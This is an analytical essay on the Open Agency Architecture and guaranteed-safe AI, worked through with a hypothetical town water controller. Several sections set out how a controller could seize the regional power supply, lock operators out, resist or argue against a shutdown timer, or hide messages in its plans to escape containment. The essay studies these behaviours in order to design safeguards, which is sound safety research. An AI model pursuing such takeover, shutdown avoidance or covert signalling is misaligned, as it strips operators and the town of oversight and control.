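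The reader who raised this problem under *A list of core AI safety problems* had in mind tools like COOL-MC, which builds a model by querying a trained policy for its action in each state it visits. The reader thought such a tool could either run until its budget ran out, leaving some states unvisited, or group the states and depend on the quality of the grouping. Leaving states unvisited gives no guarantee, because a dangerous state could be among them. With a sound grouping the guarantee still holds, and a poor grouping only makes the bound looser. Dalrymple's reply, which is correct, depends on this difference. But a sound bound can still be useless, such as a bound of 100%, which is always sound.

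He therefore mainly hoped to build the world-model out of parts, which he considered the hard part of the problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes how the proofs could then be divided into parts too. One proof might show that a treatment plant delivers clean water as long as the inflow stays below a certain rate, and another that the pumps keep the inflow below that rate. If the 20 quantities split into four groups of five, each group has 100,000 combinations, for a total of 400,000 instead of 10²⁰. The difficulty is finding the right conditions to connect the parts. Each proof has to assume the worst that its neighbours' conditions allow, so every connection makes the proven bound looser.

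Another way to shrink the problem is to check the policy while it runs. In the black-box simplex architecture, which Dalrymple includes in the 2024 thesis, a verifier checks before each action that a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The verifier only has to consider what could follow from the present state, and the backup only has to be safe, not good at the task. This suits a water network, where the backup might just close some valves, much better than an AI that negotiates contracts or designs drugs, where it isn't clear what the safe fallback would be.

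Existing results leave open whether safety can be proved for a large neural network acting in a complex environment. VGG16 is a large network, but the proofs about it cover only one answer to one slightly altered picture, not behavior in a world that changes over time. The 2024 thesis acknowledges that properties like this relate only a system's inputs to its outputs and do not establish physical safety. For policies that act over time, model checking had succeeded only in simple environments by 2023, according to Kolly and Segerie. In May 2026, Ammann still wrote that a proof about a neural network controlling a power grid might not be tractable.

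A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's article doubted that the plan could deliver a provably safe robot factory, which the reviewer considered close to the minimum an AI would have to manage to be useful. The reviewer also understood the plan to require formal verification of everything on the computers involved, presumably because an undiscovered flaw in any program could let the AI get around the proof.

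How hard it would be to prove the factory safe depends on which harms count. Keeping robots from crushing workers is close to ordinary industrial safety, and the designers can choose the layout and keep people out. But if the specification also covers what the robots do after they leave the factory, the world-model has to include everywhere they might go. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has a similar example of a household robot that must do chores without harming anyone. It lists what the specification and the world-model would contain, but gives no proof or bound.

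The reviewer wanted small prototypes that tested the hardest steps early, and expected them to fail. Segerie remained much more hopeful about the plan, but he later came to a similar view about the missing prototypes and called their absence his main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers. He and Kolly had listed a toy version of *Super Mario* with a credal-set world-model among the first projects to try, and two years later he knew of no public version. davidad gave the OAA only about a 30% chance of working in time.

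### Whether the model matches the world

Even if someone finds a proof, it applies only to the world-model, and the harm could come through something the model leaves out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers this objection in three ways.

The model can include its own uncertainty. The paper gives a simple calculation that assumes the model has at most probability δ of being wrong at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, it meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If the proof allows a risk of ε, the total risk can be as high as ε + 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

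With a threshold as low as 0.0001, the second part, the risk from errors in the model, can easily be the larger one. Suppose the water model works in hourly steps and has a one in a million chance of being wrong at each step. Over a month of 720 hours, its errors add about 0.0007 to the risk, seven times the safety threshold. For its errors to add no more than 0.0001, the model could be wrong only about once in seven million hours, or 800 years. Nobody can measure an error rate that low for a mechanism nobody has thought of. The errors may not be random either, since a policy trained inside a model will tend to exploit any mistake in it that makes the task look easier.

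The paper also argues that an AI can only be dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires an accurate model of the world. If such AIs are possible, accurate world-models must be possible too. This shows that some system could hold an accurate model, but the OAA needs one that people can read and audit. The proof also has to cover everything in advance, whereas an AI can correct its plans as it goes.

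The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps because people can argue about a written assumption. But formal models and physical tests miss different faults, which is a good reason to use both. Although a trial run on the actual pumps covers only a few conditions, it can reveal a fault that the model's builders never considered.

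The programme connects the proof to the real world through run-time monitoring. While the policy operates, software compares sensor readings with the assumptions the proof relies on. If the proof assumes that the reservoir never rises by more than half a metre in an hour and a sensor shows it rising faster, the guarantee no longer applies and operators can step in. Monitoring covers only what the sensors measure, so the proof and the monitor would both miss a contaminant that the model omits and no sensor tests for.

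## The performance threshold and the cap on reward

No controller is easier to prove safe than policy A, which does nothing. The performance threshold, τ, rules it out because the water supply fails too often under policy A. The threshold can also cap the score that guides the search, which removes the reward for gaining more power than the task needs. These two uses have different requirements, and sometimes no value of τ meets both.

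### The floor against doing nothing

Dalrymple's plan for defining harm makes a controller likely to do nothing. He wrote in a comment that "omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact", so a controller that could repair a town's broken pumps but doesn't has caused no harm under this definition. For this reason, he also wanted constructive tasks, including supplying clean water, providing food and keeping the atmosphere habitable.

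A performance floor can reject useless policies, but it doesn't guarantee that any useful policy will pass. If every way of reaching 98% carries more than ε of proven harm, no policy passes, and the town is no better off than with policy A.

This will happen more often as the specification gets broader and the model covers less. Kolly and Segerie argue that the modellers wouldn't need a complete theory of physics because the checker would stop an AI that might interfere with experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. That caution is welcome, but the checker would also stop every other action whose effects the model can't bound, including useful ones such as trying a new water treatment.

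davidad gave an example of a task that people could probably specify without causing paralysis. Robots would install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and would talk to people only through a highly structured script. The restrictions make harm easier to define. With a fixed script, for instance, nobody has to write a general definition of manipulation. He considered such tasks valuable and ambitious, though they might not be enough to end the acute risk period.

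### Why a higher chance of success rewards power

Dalrymple's argument for the cap, in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, applies even to a yes-or-no goal. Suppose the controller maximizes the probability that no household loses its water this month.

1. Any modest plan can fail. Policy B fails in 1.5% of months. Suppose that power cuts account for 0.8%, broken pumps for 0.5%, and operators who override the controller for 0.2%.
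2. These failures come from things the controller doesn't control. If it ran the power supply, it could prevent the cuts. With a large enough stock of pumps, breakdowns wouldn't matter, and if it locked the operators out, they couldn't override it.
3. Extra resources never make the best available plan worse, because the controller can leave them unused. Usually they make it at least slightly better.
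4. So as long as the probability of success is below 1, there is nearly always a more powerful policy with a higher score.

The score does not penalize the takeover. Choosing D over B raises the probability of a good month from 0.985 to 0.9999, or about 1.5 more good months in every hundred. A maximizer would choose D even if the gain were only one month in a million.

Dalrymple writes that an AI can "always" raise its chances by gaining power. That is a little too strong, because trying to gain power is itself risky. Suppose an attempt to take over the power supply works with probability q, after which the water keeps running with probability 0.9999. If the attempt fails, the town fights back and the probability drops to 0.5. The attempt is worth making only if

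q × 0.9999 + (1 − q) × 0.5 > 0.985,

which means that q has to be above 97%. A weak controller would therefore leave the power supply alone, while a more capable one with exactly the same goal would take it. Tests on the weak controller would give no warning.

Maximizing safety instead of success doesn't solve this. If only harm caused by the AI counts, the safest policy is A, and the result is paralysis. If harm from any source counts, the AI can make people safer by controlling whatever endangers them. A controller could cut the risk of flood deaths from one in 10,000 to one in a million by moving everyone out of the valley and keeping them out. The argument for the cap therefore applies directly to the OAA's main goal of preventing catastrophe.

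davidad described a related failure in which the system locks the world into "some least-harmful path". It would rule out far more possible futures than it needs to in order to keep the risk at a reasonable level, such as one catastrophe per millennium. He thought this could happen if the specification framework handled causality or decisions differently from how he hoped. The town's ε of 0.0001 a month is a similar limit, since it allows about one violation in 830 years. For the same reason, a policy shouldn't earn anything extra for getting further below it.

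### What the cap changes

The cap removes D's gain of 0.0149 over B. A risky takeover can even lower the score. With the figures above, a takeover attempt that succeeds less than 96% of the time brings the overall probability of success below 0.98.

The cap also determines when the search can stop. Dalrymple wanted a task for which it is practical to find a plan with the highest possible score. Because the score is capped, proving that a policy reaches 0.98 is enough to show that it has the highest score. Otherwise, it would have to be compared with every other policy, including strategies nobody has imagined.

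But D also gets the maximum score, so which policy the search finds may depend on where it starts. Training that begins with A and improves a little at a time could well stop at a modest pump schedule, because the score stops rising there. Kolly and Segerie, however, describe language models that supply the initial ideas for policies. If one of those ideas resembles D, the score won't push training away from it. Dalrymple concedes that the easiest plan to find may involve "an unacceptable degree of power-seeking", and he adds other terms to the score for that reason.

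Measurement errors can also make the search favour D. Suppose the search estimates each policy's performance by simulation, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low. E's true performance is 0.981, so its capped score is 0.971 half the time and 0.98 the other half, which averages 0.9755. D's true performance is far enough above the cap that it scores 0.98 either way, so its average is higher. Longer simulations mostly fix this. With 10,000 simulated months, the typical error is about 0.0014, which is more than E's 0.001 margin above the cap. With a million months, it is about 0.00014.

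The town could instead reject policies that succeed too often, by requiring a probability of success between 0.98 and 0.99, which Dalrymple's certificates could express. This rule would exclude D but accept a version of D that takes over the power supply and then deliberately cuts off a household in one month out of 70. That version has as much power as D and serves the town worse.

*Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* (2024) describes a more radical alternative, partly influenced by the OAA. Two of the researchers set out to replace utility functions, the scores that an AI would normally maximize, with goals in the form of constraints, which they call aspirations. They wanted to prevent extreme actions and the effects of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once somebody optimizes it. They first modified existing learning algorithms, but ran into problems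 that had more to do with those algorithms than with aspirations, so one of them switched to planning with a model. Dropping the score removes the pressure to maximize it, but a constraint on the result alone would still allow D's methods.

### Measures and tasks that can have a cap

A cap on probability needs a clear definition of success. Dalrymple therefore asks for a performance measure that is bounded above and below, or a yes-or-no measure.

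Without an upper limit, the score can reward reckless gambles. A town of 10,000 people uses roughly 45 million litres of water a month. If the controller's score were the expected number of litres delivered, a one-in-a-thousand chance of pumping out a lake of 100 billion litres would score 100 million, more than twice as much as supplying the town for a normal month.

Without a lower limit, very unlikely dangers can dominate the score. Suppose each person harmed lowers the score by one point, and the model includes a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster that would lower it by a trillion. That disaster lowers the expected score by 1,000, so the controller might put most of its effort into preventing it, which again favours gaining control. With a yes-or-no measure, a one-in-a-billion event can change the expected score by at most a billionth. In davidad's 2022 post, the safety features had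 an upper limit of zero, reached when nothing went wrong, but no lower limit.

The measure also has to cover the whole trajectory, including the AI's actions. If the town scored only the last day of the month, the controller could cut off the north side for four weeks to fill the reservoir and still get a full score. Recording actions lets the town distinguish two policies that deliver the same water when one sends false readings to the operators. Measuring trajectories makes it possible to penalize bad means, but somebody still has to write the rule against D's takeover.

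A cap suits a task like supplying clean water because people can say how much is enough. It would be much harder to set one for a task like designing the best possible water system. Dalrymple's limits apply to how people use the AI, but the system that searches for policies can be as powerful as necessary if it stays contained.

Kolly and Segerie list other limits for the narrow policies that handle detailed jobs. Such a policy could be restricted to one part of its environment and one level of abstraction, and it might act only when several policies agree, as in aircraft systems with triple redundancy. Restricting where a policy can act is a stronger limit than a cap, since a controller that can operate only the equipment inside one pumping station can't carry out D's plan. The top-level policy is harder to confine because its job includes writing the rewards for the narrow ones. Unless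 those rewards are also capped, the narrow policies have an incentive to gain power, though only for the minute or so that each one lasts.

### When only a powerful policy is good enough

The cap protects the town only if an ordinary policy can reach it. Suppose the modellers, to be careful, add a more severe drought to the credal set, and the harm bounds don't change. B and E can only schedule the town's existing pumps, so their worst-case performance falls. But D can use the region's electricity to pump water from the next valley.

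| Policy | Original forecasts | Capped score | With the severe drought | Capped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.985 | 0.98 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| D | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.990 | 0.98 |
| E | 0.981 | 0.98 | 0.966 | 0.966 |

Now only D, the most power-seeking policy, passes, although the modellers meant to be cautious. D also has the highest capped score, so the search favours it. The cap still removes the reward for going from 0.98 to 0.99, but a search that has reached only 0.97 can improve its score by choosing a policy that takes over the power supply.

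Slack in the proof can do the same. Suppose B's true worst case is 0.985, but the best available proof shows only 0.97. With the same slack, D still passes because it has a larger margin.

Pessimism about people could count against D, for example if the credal set includes residents who fight the takeover. But B depends on people too, such as repair crews who turn up when a pump fails. A policy that replaces the crews with its own machines might be easier to certify than one that relies on them.

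The length of the task matters even more. Suppose the goal is ten years without an interruption and the months are independent. With the original forecasts, B succeeds with probability 0.985¹²⁰, or about 16%, while D succeeds with probability 0.9999¹²⁰, or about 99%. A cap of 98% would strongly favour D. To reach 98% over a decade, a policy could fail in only about one month in 5,900. Dalrymple doesn't specify a period for his 98%, which is modest for a month but extreme for the decades that his 2022 post suggests for the top-level policy.

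This difficulty is greatest for the OAA's main purpose, ending the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie's examples of actions that might do this are "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot. A reader commenting on Dalrymple's list pointed out that a hostile AI could wait for any temporary protection to end, unless the system was supposed to stop every powerful AI that people hadn't approved. The reply confirmed that the system was supposed to do this.

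Suppose better defences could give the world a 95% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe, and only control over all large computers could raise this to 98%. A 98% threshold would then require that control. People might decide they want it, and Dalrymple says countries should negotiate and agree on the objectives. But a numerical threshold doesn't show whether people have agreed to give the AI that power or the AI only needs it to meet the threshold.

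### Lowering the threshold or refusing the task

The simplest response is to lower τ. At 0.965, B and E pass again, and D loses its advantage. Dalrymple doesn't suggest this, but his wording allows it, since he offers 98% only as an example.

The town can't lower τ indefinitely, because at some point A passes too. If doing nothing gets the town through 85% of months in the severe drought, τ has to be above 0.85 and no higher than 0.97, the highest score that can be proved for an ordinary policy. To find this range, somebody has to judge which policies count as ordinary as well as score them.

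Lowering τ does a town little harm when the worst result is a dry tap. When the task is to prevent a catastrophe, lowering τ from 98% to 95% means accepting a risk of catastrophe three percentage points higher. People would be reluctant to do that, and an argument for keeping the threshold high would also be an argument for D.

Refusing the task is closer to something Dalrymple did propose. He expected a policy to stay in its box if the proof about it was too weak. This works when no policy passes, but it doesn't help with D, which has a valid proof and meets both thresholds, so the checker would approve it. To refuse here, people would have to notice that only a policy that gains power can pass, and decide they would rather have no controller.

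At the stakeholder review that davidad planned to hold before deployment, residents would probably reject a controller that takes over the regional power supply if the report they read mentions the takeover. They couldn't easily find the takeover themselves by inspecting the policy, because the policy is a neural network.

Dalrymple's other suggestions would help with this problem, though he didn't offer them as answers to it. A smaller task, like installing solar panels, gives an AI less reason to gain power and makes 98% easier to reach by ordinary means. The town could also spend more computing time on B's proof before concluding that only D will do. This would help with slack, but not if B really does fail in the worst drought.

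Dalrymple wanted a penalty for departing from the status quo. If large enough, it would make B outscore D even in the severe drought, but B would still fall short of 0.98.

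## Choosing among the policies that pass

Policies B, D and E all meet both thresholds for the town's water supply. Nothing in the rule favours B and E, which make modest changes, over D, which takes over the regional power supply. Any satisficing rule has this gap, because it doesn't rank the options that are good enough.

The cap removes the reward for choosing D, but a search can still find D. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, made a stronger version of this objection on LessWrong in 2011. A satisficer accepts any action that is likely enough to reach its target, including turning itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer is at least as likely to reach the target as anything else. For the water controller, the equivalent is a policy F that always takes whichever action gives the highest chance of an uninterrupted supply. F passes if its harm bound stays below ε, although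 it is the kind of maximizer that the cap was meant to avoid.

Dalrymple suggested several additions to the thresholds that could help with the choice.

### Penalizing departures from the status quo

Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* proposes lowering a plan's score the further the world diverges from the status quo trajectory, the course events would take if no powerful AI acted. Suppose the town rates each policy's departure from that trajectory on a scale of 0 to 1 and subtracts a tenth of the rating from the capped score. The ratings here are invented.

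| Policy | Departure | Capped score | With penalty | With penalty, severe drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.979 | 0.965 |

E now ranks first under the original forecasts, and B ranks first in the severe drought. The town doesn't need an exact weight, because with these ratings any weight between about 0.02 and 8 keeps both A and D out of first place. With a smaller weight, D wins in the drought, and with a larger one the town is back to doing nothing.

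In the severe drought, when only D reaches 0.98, the result depends on whether the town ranks the policies or tests them first. If it ranks them and then tests the winner, it tests B, which fails, and the controller stays in its box. If it tests them first, only D is left, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice. Dalrymple puts the penalty in the score that guides the search, and the proof comes afterwards. His order is safer, but only if nobody responds to the failure by shrinking the penalty.

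The penalty also brings back optimization, because the search now looks for the smallest departure. Suppose the model predicts that 100 of the town's 1,000 households will plant gardens this spring, and a reliable water supply would lead another 50 to do so. A controller can reduce its departure by stopping those 50 from planting. Dalrymple wrote that, by default, the penalty encourages an AI to take control of irrelevant variables so that they turn out as predicted.

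### Staying agnostic about people

His remedy is a credal set that assumes very little about human behaviour. For the gardens, it would contain a forecast in which no household wants one, a forecast in which all 1,000 do, and every forecast in between. The penalty then depends on the largest departure under any forecast. A controller that holds the number at 100 would depart by 900 households if all 1,000 wanted a garden. A controller that leaves people alone would depart only by the 50 or so households that start a garden because of the better supply, so its worst case is smaller.

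Dalrymple doesn't spell out the comparison, and it works only if both trajectories use the same forecast. If the town compared everything with a fixed prediction of 100 gardens, a controller that held the number at 100 would not depart from it, however uncertain the rest of the model was.

Agnosticism should also count against D. The engineers who run the regional power supply might have used it in many different ways, and D overrides all of those choices, whereas B and E do not interfere with the engineers.

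But the same agnosticism can count against B, which relies on repair crews. The modellers therefore have to be agnostic about gardens and fairly confident about repair crews. Somebody has to decide how confident to be about each kind of behaviour, and a mistake in either direction can favour control.

People could also remove the agnosticism deliberately. In the comments, Dalrymple described someone replacing it with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The superintelligence in the box would still make only factual claims about its proposed policy, but the policy would probably involve trying to persuade people once it was running. He treated this as misuse, which he hoped to prevent by limiting and monitoring large-scale computing.

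### Defining divergence

The comment about nervous systems was part of an exchange with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI on LessWrong. Dai was worried about AI-powered persuasion that would leave everyone "effectively insane". Dalrymple replied that the penalty and the agnosticism would steer the search away from policies that propagandize. Dai then asked how Dalrymple would define "divergence". An AI that achieves anything has countless knock-on effects, so the penalty has to permit those while still forbidding propaganda.

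Another reader replied to this question but admitted that the reply wasn't a direct answer. The reader suggested that the AI might not need propaganda because the plan already requires global agreement. A time limit would also make a plan less likely to depend on changing people's values, though the reader still expected some interference with them. These points concern how much an AI would gain from persuading people, but they don't specify what a designer should calculate.

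davidad came closer to a definition in a separate comment about systems that lock the world into one path. He proposed what he called a FEEF objective, short for "free energy of the expected future". It compares the outcomes when the AI acts with the outcomes when it doesn't, keeping only the cases without the AI in which the goal happens to be met. The AI should make the difference between the two as small as possible.

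For the water supply, the filtered comparison is with the nine months in ten when the taps keep running under policy A. This fixes a flaw in the simple penalty. Suppose the schools close whenever the water fails. B keeps them open more often than the status quo does, and that counts against B under the simple penalty. It doesn't count against B in the filtered comparison, because the schools are open anyway in the months when the water lasts.

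The usual way to measure such a difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If a policy guarantees something that had a one in 2ᵏ chance in the comparison, it adds k bits to the divergence. For example, if there is a one in 10,000 chance each month that somebody seizes the regional power supply, and D makes a seizure certain, D adds 13.3 bits.

The formula needs an adjustment because the KL divergence is infinite if a policy can lead to an outcome that never occurs in the comparison. The filtered months contain no water supply failures, but every policy sometimes fails. The town could keep enough failed months to make up 2% of the comparison, matching τ. The remaining difference in reliability then adds only 0.001 bits for B and 0.03 for D, so the seizure accounts for nearly all of the gap between them.

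The KL divergence also counts trivial details, which can distort the comparison between B and D. Suppose the operators normally pick at random between two equally good pumps each evening, and B always runs the newer one. That adds one bit a night to B's divergence, or 30 bits over the month. If D leaves the choice of pump to the operators, D then looks less disruptive than B. The town would have to decide which differences matter before measuring them, which is much the same difficulty Dai raised.

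Another reader of the list suggested a way to remove the incentive without a penalty. The town would calculate the chance of success as if the power supply had stayed in its usual hands, whatever the controller did to it, so D would gain nothing from the takeover. But the calculation wouldn't count against a controller that disrupted the power supply by accident, and the town would still need to list what to hold fixed.

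davidad has a more specific rule for persuasion. Until somebody solves the full problem of aligning AI with human values, he thinks very powerful systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people have agreed in advance. This allows a controller to affect a household that plants a garden because the water is reliable, but not to send it a leaflet about gardening. One way to enforce the rule would be for AI systems of roughly human ability to examine each proposed action and reject any that could be read as a meaningful message. This is easier to apply than a general measure of divergence, though it would do nothing about D, since seizing a power station doesn't send anybody a message.

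### The shutdown timer

A deadline makes power less useful to an AI. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in *The Shutdown Problem*). But an AI that only has to achieve its goal by a deadline has less reason to prevent a shutdown after it, as Dalrymple argues in his post about the timer, *You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow*.

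The timer is part of the score that guides the search. According to davidad, no part of the reward depends on what happens after the deadline, so the policy gains nothing by staying on. A reader asked what would stop an AI from convincing people that respecting the timer was a bad idea. davidad replied that it would have no reason to, unless it had learned a different goal from the one in its score, and he relied on the proof to rule that out. He also hoped that the policy would care "quite a lot" about shutting itself down gracefully on time.

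Kolly and Segerie quote him as distinguishing the timer from a shutdown button. An AI that loses reward when people press a button has a reason to keep them away from it. A timer sets the shutdown time in advance, but people need some other means to stop a misbehaving policy early.

The timer's effect on D depends on how long the takeover takes. Suppose D needs ten days to get control of the power supply. With a 30-day timer, it has 20 days left to benefit, and its performance of 0.9999 already takes the whole month into account. With a seven-day timer, D can't finish the takeover, while B and E work as before. A more capable AI could take over faster, so the timer would have to be shorter.

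Repeated runs make this harder. If training gives the first week's policy credit for good results in the second week, the first policy learns to prepare for its successor and may start the takeover. davidad said a pause between runs works only if it blocks this credit during training. In the OAA, people decide whether to redeploy the top-level policy, but that policy automatically decides whether to redeploy the narrow ones. A series of one-minute policies could therefore carry out a takeover lasting days if the policy above them has planned it.

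A score that leaves out everything after the deadline doesn't measure the condition in which the controller leaves the town, so the controller could empty the reservoir on the last night and still get full marks. Kolly and Segerie's version of the negative reward also requires the agent to shut down gracefully. For a water system, that requirement would have to cover the reservoir's level and the wear on the pumps.

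### Limits on complexity

*A list of core AI safety problems* also calls for limits and penalties on the complexity of plans. Dalrymple wanted these to stop a dangerous AI from escaping its box. An AI might hide messages in a plan, or perhaps enough information to rebuild itself elsewhere, and a short plan leaves less room for this.

A size limit might also separate B from D. B may need only a pump timetable of a few kilobytes, whereas D has to include a way to seize and run a power system. If that takes megabytes, a limit of 100 kilobytes excludes D and keeps B and E.

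But a short policy can be dangerous. If the power company never changed its default password, a few lines of code might be enough for D. F is short too, because "take the action with the highest chance of success" is a single instruction. However, F has to predict the results of its actions, which would be hard for a small policy with no access to the world-model. Dalrymple's proposed policy network is much smaller than the AI that finds it, which helps guard against F.

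A tight limit would also exclude useful policies. Dalrymple expected that ending the acute risk period would probably take plans too complex for people to understand, and any limit that allows those plans may also allow D.

### Drawing a policy at random

If many policies pass, the AI that proposes one of them can send a message through its choice. In davidad's analysis, the AI can't send anything if only one answer meets the specification. If several answers differ only in some unimportant way, such as the order of a list, software can convert them to a single standard form. If the answers behave differently, he wanted to limit the number of distinct behaviours that pass, so that the AI could send perhaps two bits a day.

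The choice among B, D and E carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. A real water system would allow far more. If a policy picks one of four interchangeable pumps every hour, it can send 48 bits a day.

For problems with too many acceptable answers to limit in this way, he proposed entropy regularization, which rewards a policy during training for spreading its choices widely. He suggested doing this with GFlowNets, networks that learn to produce each option with a probability proportional to its score. He hoped to prove a limit on how far the policy's behaviour could be from the average of all correct behaviours, but hadn't worked out the details. Such a limit would also restrict how much information the AI could convey through its choices.

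Random selection weakens the pull towards any particular policy, including D. But with three policies and an even draw, D still has a one in three chance. With more policies, the odds could be much worse, because power makes more plans succeed. Suppose there are 1,000 pump schedules, of which only 20 reach 0.98 on the existing electricity supply, but all 1,000 reach it with the whole region's electricity. That makes 1,020 passing policies, and an even draw picks one that takes over the region's electricity about 98% of the time.

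The town therefore needs to weight the draw. If each takeover has a departure of 13.3 bits and the town halves a policy's weight for every bit, a takeover becomes 10,000 times less likely than a policy that changes almost nothing. The 1,000 takeovers together have a weight of 0.1, against 20 for the ordinary schedules, so the chance of a takeover falls to about 0.5%. This works only if the town's measure of departure ignores trivial details. Otherwise B would be penalized more for its 30 bits than D for its takeover.

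davidad expected that enough GFlowNet training would penalize complexity, and also penalize picking suspiciously among equally complex options. He wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025, modelled on research into "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until they encounter a trigger.

### Quantilizers and aspirations

Jessica Taylor introduced a related method, the quantilizer, in 2015. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans that experienced water engineers would propose. It ranks those plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how likely the engineers were to propose it.

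A plan in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other plan is never chosen. So if one in a million of the engineers' plans involves seizing the power supply, a quantilizer that draws from the top 2% has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of picking such a plan. The same multiplier limits the expected harm of any kind, including kinds that nobody has specified, which neither of Dalrymple's thresholds can do.

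A threshold rule behaves like a quantilizer if the policies come from the engineers' distribution. The town draws plans until one reaches 0.98, so if 2% of plans do, q is 2%. The methods differ in the severe drought if only takeovers reach 0.98, because the town then keeps drawing until it finds one. In that case q is one in a million, and the limit on the chance of a takeover is 100%. A quantilizer with q fixed at 2% would still return one of the better ordinary plans, even though that plan reaches only about 0.97.

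Taylor's method is weakest for ending the acute risk period, which is where the OAA needs it most. Water engineers' experience gives the town a good base distribution, but nobody has experience of ending the acute risk period. If only one human plan in a billion would work, q has to be tiny, and the quantilizer loses most of its protection against rare dangers.

davidad discussed a similar method in connection with chatbots trained on human feedback. In theory, a model that stays as close as possible to a trusted one, while always exceeding a reward threshold, gives the same results as filtering the trusted model's answers. He thought this would be hard to achieve with ordinary training, because the model would settle on a few high-scoring answers before the penalty for departing from the trusted model took effect. Filtering avoids this problem but can be expensive. A town that accepts 2%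 of plans needs 50 draws on average, and if one plan in a billion works, it needs a billion.

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig, develops aspiration-based designs, in which the goal is for certain variables to fall within a range. For example, people could ask a climate-managing AI to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The team distinguishes this from satisficing, in which an agent stops before the maximum but still has an objective where more is better. The team thinks such an objective leaves the agent exposed to Goodhart's law.

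Their agents use the freedom a range gives them to look for safer ways of reaching the goal. At each step, the planner works out which results are still possible after each action, compares them with its aspiration, and rates the actions on safety criteria. It then picks at random among those that look safe and adjusts its aspiration in response to good or bad luck. The criteria are meant to be generic, such as how much an action changes the environment or lets the agent change it later.

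In the water supply example, both B and D would satisfy an aspiration of at least 0.98, so the criteria would decide between them. D would score badly on a criterion that measures the agent's ability to change the world. Like Dalrymple's penalty, the design therefore needs a formula for "too much change" that works outside simple test environments, which is difficult to find.

### When a bargaining solver makes the choice

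In the 2022 plan, davidad gave the final choice to a bargaining solver, which calculates how useful each policy is to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal one. The August 2023 list also includes a bargaining method that guarantees Pareto-optimality. It includes the 98% cap too, but without an explanation of how the cap and the bargaining method would work together.

They can easily conflict. Suppose the stakeholders are the north and south sides of the town, and each side's utility is its chance of an uninterrupted supply. D gives both sides a better chance than B or E, so neither B nor E is Pareto-optimal and the solver has to choose D.

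If the solver maximizes performance, the safety threshold still holds as long as the solver chooses only among policies with a valid proof. The performance threshold becomes irrelevant, because the solver picks the best policy available even when others reach 0.98. The search also no longer has the cap as a stopping point.

Capping the stakeholders' utilities would restore the performance threshold. Both sides of the town would then get 0.98 from each of B, D and E, and all three would be Pareto-optimal. Dalrymple's solver uses public randomness that anyone can verify. If it drew one of the three at random, D would again have a one in three chance of being chosen, so the town would still need a penalty or weights.

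The solver could also count what people lose under D. If the regional power company is a stakeholder, it would prefer B. davidad later explained that the bargain covers only Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, so a policy that leaves the company worse off than before isn't eligible. But a more elaborate version of D could include a payment to the company that covers its losses. If nobody's utility is lowered by having one controller run everything, that version is eligible and would probably be chosen.

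A policy that maximizes the capped score minus a penalty for departing from the status quo is also Pareto-optimal with respect to the capped score and the size of the departure. So a Pareto-optimal policy can still be mild. Choosing one becomes dangerous when the utilities leave out what an extreme policy sacrifices.

### The missing toy example

All of these methods add something to the thresholds. The reader who proposed the strawberry formula under davidad's 2022 post hoped that the credal set would be enough by itself. The reader expected that whenever an unfriendly AI tried to slip something past people, at least one model in the set would expose it, so the AI's policy would fail in the worst case. The models would still keep enough ordinary probability for reasonable policies to pass.

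The reader said that much of the plan's work depended on this, and described the optimization in the hoped-for toy example as "neither meliorization nor satisfaction". Meliorizing means switching to any option that improves on the current one. In such an example, B and E might pass while D failed, even though nobody had written a rule about the power supply.

D shows why this is hard. D fails only if, under some model in the set, its takeover violates the safety specification or interrupts the water. If, in one model, engineers fight back and cut off the electricity, D's performance collapses and it fails. If D would succeed without harming anyone under every model, it passes however pessimistic the evaluation is, because neither power nor loss of control counts as harm under the thresholds.

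Dalrymple does not appear to have published such an example. Even the *Super Mario* prototype, whose absence Segerie later noted, would have been less demanding, since it only had to use a credal-set world-model. Under Kolly and Segerie's article, a commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy for half a year wrote that neither of them could work out what such a game was meant to be. Another commenter guessed that it meant a simulation of the gatekeeper, the Safeguarded AI system that checks proofs and limits what an AI can do. This commenter later pointed to an ARIA funding call for a version in a video game. To test the reader's idea, the game would have to let the AI win by seizing power, and the thresholds would have to reject that strategy without a rule written for that purpose.

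## How the thresholds were to be set

Dalrymple never set values for the two thresholds. He gave a few figures, most of them as examples, and separately described a procedure through which the people affected would choose the actual values.

### The figures and their units

The figures come from *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, and a LessWrong comment by davidad.

| Figure | What it measures | Period | Status |
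|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Chance of success at which the score stops rising | None given | Example |
| 10⁻⁴ | Chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing | One run of the model, length not given | Example |
| One per millennium | Rate of catastrophic events | Any | Example |
| 0.6% | Chance of an accident if developers use only AI with guarantees | None given | Assumption in a model |
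| More than 5% | Share of unconstrained AI's value that AI with guarantees still earns | Until the acute risk period ends, in under 15 years | Condition for cooperation |

Only the 5% is a requirement, and it concerns economic value rather than risk.

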